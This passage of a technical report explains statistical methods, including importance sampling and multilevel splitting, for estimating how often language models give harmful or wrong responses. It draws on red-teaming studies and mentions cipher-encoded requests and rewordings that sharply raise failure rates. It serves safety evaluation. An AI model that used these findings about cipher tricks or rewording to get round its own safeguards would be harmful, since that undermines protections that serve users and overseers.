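An evaluator can sometimes choose trials so that normally rare failures happen often, then correct the estimate for that choice. The estimate then comes from observed failures rather than from a curve fitted to a sample with few of them. The evaluator still has to guess where failures are likely, but in most of these methods a bad guess makes the estimate noisy rather than biased.

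### Importance sampling

In an earlier section, the running example's failure rate rose from 0.5% to 2.1% under the assumption that half of real attacks fall in category A and the rest are spread evenly over the other eleven. Counting each failure in A six times and the failure in B about 0.55 times gives the same result. Failures in A count six times because A makes up half of the attacks but only a twelfth of the test. Importance sampling applies the same correction to a sample that the evaluator has deliberately made unrepresentative.

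Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of prompt *x* in deployment and *Q*(*x*) its probability in the test. *Q* is called the proposal distribution. If *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when trial *i* fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *n* trials is

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *y<sub>i</sub>* *P*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)/*Q*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)

Sampling from *Q* draws prompt *x* with probability *Q*(*x*), which cancels the denominator of the weight *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). If *Q* gives some probability to every deployed prompt that can fail, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated tests equals the failure rate under *P*.

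Suppose one deployed query in 1,000 hides its request in a cipher, and the model fails on 5% of these prompts but never on ordinary ones. The overall failure rate is 0.005%, and a plain sample of 600 queries has a 97% chance of containing no failures. If the evaluator instead makes each of the 600 trials a cipher prompt with probability 0.5, the test produces 15 failures on average. Each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so 15 failures give an estimate of 15 × 0.002/600, which equals the true rate of 0.005%. The estimate's relative error is about 25%, and plain sampling would need about 308,000 trials to match it.

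### How weights can mislead

Suppose that ordinary prompts fail once in 10,000 times. Because they make up 99.9% of queries, they cause two-thirds of all failures, and the true rate is 0.015%. The same 600-trial test has a 97% chance of containing no ordinary-prompt failures, in which case the estimate averages 0.005%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.0025% to 0.0075%. The interval is narrow, but the estimate is only a third of the true rate. In the other 3% of tests, an ordinary prompt fails with a weight of about 2, a thousand times the weight of a cipher failure, and the estimate jumps to more than twenty times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate over all tests, but almost none of them is close to it.

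Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of such an estimate into two parts. Divided by the square of the true rate, it equals

(1/*n*) [(1 − *h*)/*h* + *D*/*h*]

where *h* is the share of test trials expected to fail. *D* measures how unevenly the weights are spread among failures, and equals their variance divided by their squared mean. When only cipher prompts fail, *D* is zero. When ordinary prompts can fail too, *D* is about 222 and the relative error is 385%, slightly worse than the 333% from plain sampling.

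The evaluator usually can't see this problem in the data, because in 97% of tests all the observed failures have the same weight. An effective sample size calculated from those weights would look perfect. Yang and colleagues warn that effective sample size can stay high while the test misses important ways of failing.

One protection against a bad proposal is to draw a share *λ* of the trials from the deployment distribution, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does. No weight can then exceed 1/*λ*, and for rare failures the variance is at most about 1/*λ* times that of plain sampling, but the intervals can still be misleadingly narrow. The cipher test already had nearly this protection, with *λ* close to one half.

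A judge's mistakes can also receive large weights. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, the 300 or so ordinary prompts produce about three false flags, which add a percentage point to a failure rate of 0.005% or 0.015%.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose a score measures how close a trial has come to failing. If one trial in ten passes a low threshold, one in ten of those passes a higher threshold, and one in ten of those fails, the failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The evaluator estimates each fraction separately. For each stage after the first, the evaluator copies the trials that passed the previous threshold and continues or changes the copies at random.

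With 200 independent trials at each of the three stages, the product of the stage estimates has a relative error of about 38%. Plain sampling with 600 trials has a relative error of 129%, and would need about 7,000 trials to reach 38%. For a failure rate of one in a billion, nine stages of 200 trials each give a relative error of about 70%, and plain sampling would need about two billion trials to match that. The errors for the staged estimates are a best case because they assume independent trials, and copies of the same trial tend to resemble one another.

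Adaptive multilevel splitting sets the thresholds during the test, for example at the score that a tenth of the current trials exceed. This can add a small bias to the estimate. Webb and colleagues used an adaptive version on image models in 2019, and GA-AMLS, which Parulekar and Liu tested on small language models, is a related method.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to responses while the model is still generating them. At set points, the method sorts the unfinished responses into bins by how likely each seems to end in failure, then gives every bin about the same number of copies.

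Suppose 6 of 600 unfinished responses look risky. The method makes 300 copies from those six and keeps 300 drawn from the other 594. The risky copies share a weight of 1%, and the others share 99%. If a tenth of the risky copies go on to fail and none of the others do, the test contains 30 failures on average instead of 0.6, and the average estimate is still 0.1%. However, all 300 risky copies come from the same six beginnings, and the count of six has a relative error of about 41%, which more copies don't reduce.

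Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator defines the bins, but the choice of bins greatly affects its variance. In one experiment, a 33-million-parameter story-writing model continued a fixed opening, and a response counted as a failure if a classifier gave it a high enough toxicity score. Each estimate used 14,336 responses.

| How the method formed bins | Runs with an estimate of zero | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
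|---|---|---|
| At random | 91% | 0.18 |
| By toxicity score so far | 6% | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal activations, then by toxicity score | 3% | 2.16 |

Plain sampling would have given an estimate of zero in about 84% of runs. Scoring by toxicity from the start rarely gave zero, but it was less efficient than plain sampling because the score is a poor predictor of how a story will end when the story has barely started.

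The reference rate, 1.24 in 100,000, came from 1,048,576 plain responses. Only about 13 of these were failures, so the exact 95% interval for the reference runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. The average estimates from the best bins were within 1% to 4% of the reference, but the reference is too imprecise to show that they were that close to the true rate.

Failures were much more common with Llama-3.1-8B and harmful requests. Liu and colleagues used 1,024 responses per estimate and five runs. For disinformation, where the reference rate was 2.6%, estimates from their best version of splitting had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, while the binomial formula gives about 0.50 for plain sampling. For illegal goods, where the reference rate was 0.25%, the standard deviation was 0.07 points with splitting and 0.16 with plain sampling. Splitting therefore seems worth using only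 for the rarer failures.

Weighted ensembles also have an advantage when evaluators later broaden the definition of failure. Liu and colleagues reused their old samples after lowering the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference rate from 0.004% to 0.029%. At the lowest threshold, their method's estimates were off by 1% to 14%. Estimates from two methods that had learned to target the original failures were off by about 60%, because those methods had rarely sampled the newly included responses.

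### Estimating how often random inputs cause a failure

Much of this work builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a small transformer ranks a particular token first when its inputs come from a known random distribution, such as strings of Spanish tokens. Parulekar and Liu also used this kind of test. For each distribution and model, Wu and Hilton selected up to 256 tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about 65,536 model calls. In that many plain samples, even the most common of these tokens would rank first less than once on average.

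They tried two kinds of importance sampling. The simpler one chooses the token at each position independently, giving more probability to tokens that tend to raise the target's score. The more flexible one takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score together. The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

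| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant estimate | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to output scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The simpler proposal distribution worked better for the smallest model, and the more flexible one worked better for the largest. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to interactions between tokens. The analyst therefore still has to choose a level of complexity, but for the proposal distribution instead of the model of failure rates.

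An estimate about four times too low has a loss of 1.48, and one about five times too low has a loss of 2.62, so even the best method left large errors. The results also include a correction that an evaluator couldn't normally make. Before scoring each token, Wu and Hilton adjusted the method's estimate with a three-parameter curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. This correction avoids estimates of zero, but the estimates are no longer unbiased.

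Kim and colleagues learned a proposal distribution without looking inside the model. They varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to create about 100,000 versions of each. Failures were concentrated in a few versions. For one problem, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Their method starts from a uniform distribution over the possible values of each name or number, samples a batch, and shifts probability towards the values that appear in failures. After ten rounds, it uses the learned distribution for importance sampling.

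The largest gain was a 156-fold reduction in the number of trials, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, but each trial took the majority answer from 16 attempts. With four attempts per trial, the reduction on the same problem was only 1.06-fold. Majority voting removes scattered errors and leaves systematic ones, which are easier to target. Most red teaming counts a single harmful response as a failure, so majority voting is a poor match for it. Most of the other gains were between one-fold and ten-fold, and Kim and colleagues expect the method to help little when failures are spread out.

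These gains are also somewhat optimistic because Kim and colleagues selected the settings with the best trade-off between interval width and number of trials, after excluding those whose coverage was far from 99%. An evaluator who doesn't know the true failure rate can't make that selection. The paper's title refers to 99.999% reliability, which means a failure rate of 0.001%, but most of the measured rates were well above that. The failure rates they highlight for one problem, using 16 attempts, ranged from 0.025% to 0.061%. Where they saw no failures in a million trials, they could report only an upper limit of 0.00053%.

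### Estimating how often one prompt fails

For a single prompt, the uncertainty comes from the model's random responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

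Drawing responses from an altered version of the model that fails more often can reduce the number of samples needed. The estimator is the same as before, with *x* now a whole response, *P*(*x*) its probability under the original model and *Q*(*x*) its probability under the altered one. Each weight *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences accumulate. A 200-token response has a weight of about 1/17,000 if every token is 5% more likely under the altered model, and about 28,500 if every token is 5% less likely. A good altered model therefore has to fail often, but in ways close to those in which the original fails.

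Angell and colleagues report that, across five models, their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They excluded requests that had no failures in 10,000 responses from plain sampling, so the lowest reference rate was one in 10,000. This exclusion also distorts the comparison near that limit. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a failure and being included, and its reference rate is then at least ten times too high. Some of the paper's estimates, including one of five in a trillion, are far too low for plain sampling to check.

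Rewording a request could change its estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, one harmless-looking wording change raised the estimate from five in a trillion to 0.15%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how often the model fails when users phrase the same request in their own words.

Yang and colleagues also sample from an altered model, but they chose events whose true probabilities they could calculate. In most of their tests, the event is a particular token appearing anywhere in a response. To get a reference value for the event's probability, they add up the token's probability at each step until it first appears. If the token has a one-in-a-billion chance at each of ten steps, the response contributes ten in a billion to the reference value even if the token never appears. The reference values for their rarest events had relative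 standard errors of about 1%.

The tests covered more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For single-token events rarer than one in ten million, importance sampling was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation needed to prepare the altered model. But with 128 responses per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for these events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. This is impressive for such rare events, but the estimates are still too rough for decisions that depend on a factor of two or three.

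When the failure is a single token, its probability is available at every step and gives a clear signal for preparing the altered model. A failure such as an agent deleting important data has no such signal, so Yang and colleagues use a separate score to guide the preparation. They argue that the score should cover every way of failing, even if it also covers many harmless responses. If the score misses some failures, the altered model may rarely produce them, and the estimate will usually be too low, as in the cipher example.

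### When more samples don't remove the bias

The "recombined activations" method in the earlier table is designed to estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton record the model's final internal activations for 65,536 random inputs and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives over four billion artificial records, some of which would make the model choose the target token.

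The artificial records have the right distribution only if the two parts are independent, and a lack of correlation does not guarantee independence. When Wu and Hilton used many more samples, the method improved but levelled off at a worse accuracy than importance sampling. They attribute this to the independence assumption. They still think such methods can be useful when failures are too hard to find. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gave a chosen hash, but treating the output as random would give nearly the right probability of that hash.

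Extrapolating from altered models has the same weakness. Suppose an evaluator blends a failure-prone model with the original and measures a failure rate of 10% when the failure-prone model's share is 100%, 2% when it is 75%, and 0.2% when it is 50%. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these rates predicts a rate of 0.0045% for the original model. But the rate fell first by a factor of 5 and then by a factor of 10, and if that factor keeps doubling, the prediction is 0.00025%, eighteen times lower. With more samples from the three blends, we would know their rates more precisely, but we still wouldn't know which curve holds closer to the original. Importance sampling avoids this choice because it weights each failure by its probability under the original model.

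### What access each method requires

The table compares the methods. "Unbiased" assumes that the proposal gives some probability to every possible failure.

| Method | Choice the evaluator makes | Unbiased if that choice is poor? | Lowest rate checked, roughly | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Proposal for test inputs | Yes | 1 in 10,000 | Known input probabilities and graded outputs |
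| Liu and colleagues | Bins for unfinished responses | Yes | 1 in 80,000 | Ability to continue a partial response; activations for the best version |
| Angell and colleagues | Altered model | Yes | 1 in 10,000 | Weights |
| Yang and colleagues | Altered model | Yes | 1 in a billion | Weights |
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Proposal for test inputs | Yes for independent tokens, approximately for the random walk, before the fitted correction | 1 in a billion | Weights, to calculate gradients |
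| Wu and Hilton, recombined activations | How to split the activations | No | 1 in a billion | Activations and the output layer |

Developers can use all of these methods, and so can outside evaluators if the weights are public. Angell and colleagues leave to future work a version that would need only output probabilities and the ability to supply the start of the model's response. If an interface provides the probability of any chosen token, an outsider can use the calculation behind Yang's references to estimate how often a single forbidden token appears, but not how often the model produces a whole harmful response.

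For a closed model, Kim and colleagues' approach is the most practical, but it requires knowing how likely each input is in both the test and the population of interest. Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if the evaluator can calculate the ratio of these two probabilities. This is possible when a program fills in templates at known rates and the population of interest is the one those templates define. It isn't possible when a human expert writes the prompts, because nobody knows how likely the expert was to write a particular prompt or how likely real attackers are to send it. For the 600 prompts in the running example, an evaluator could at most reweight whole categories, which assumes that the test prompts in each category resemble real attacks of that kind.

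Learning a proposal also requires observed failures. At a failure rate of 0.025%, a first batch of 500 trials, the smallest that Kim and colleagues used, has only a 12% chance of containing one. An evaluator limited to 600 trials would have to base the proposal on earlier tests or expert judgement, and should reserve some trials for inputs that nobody expects to fail.
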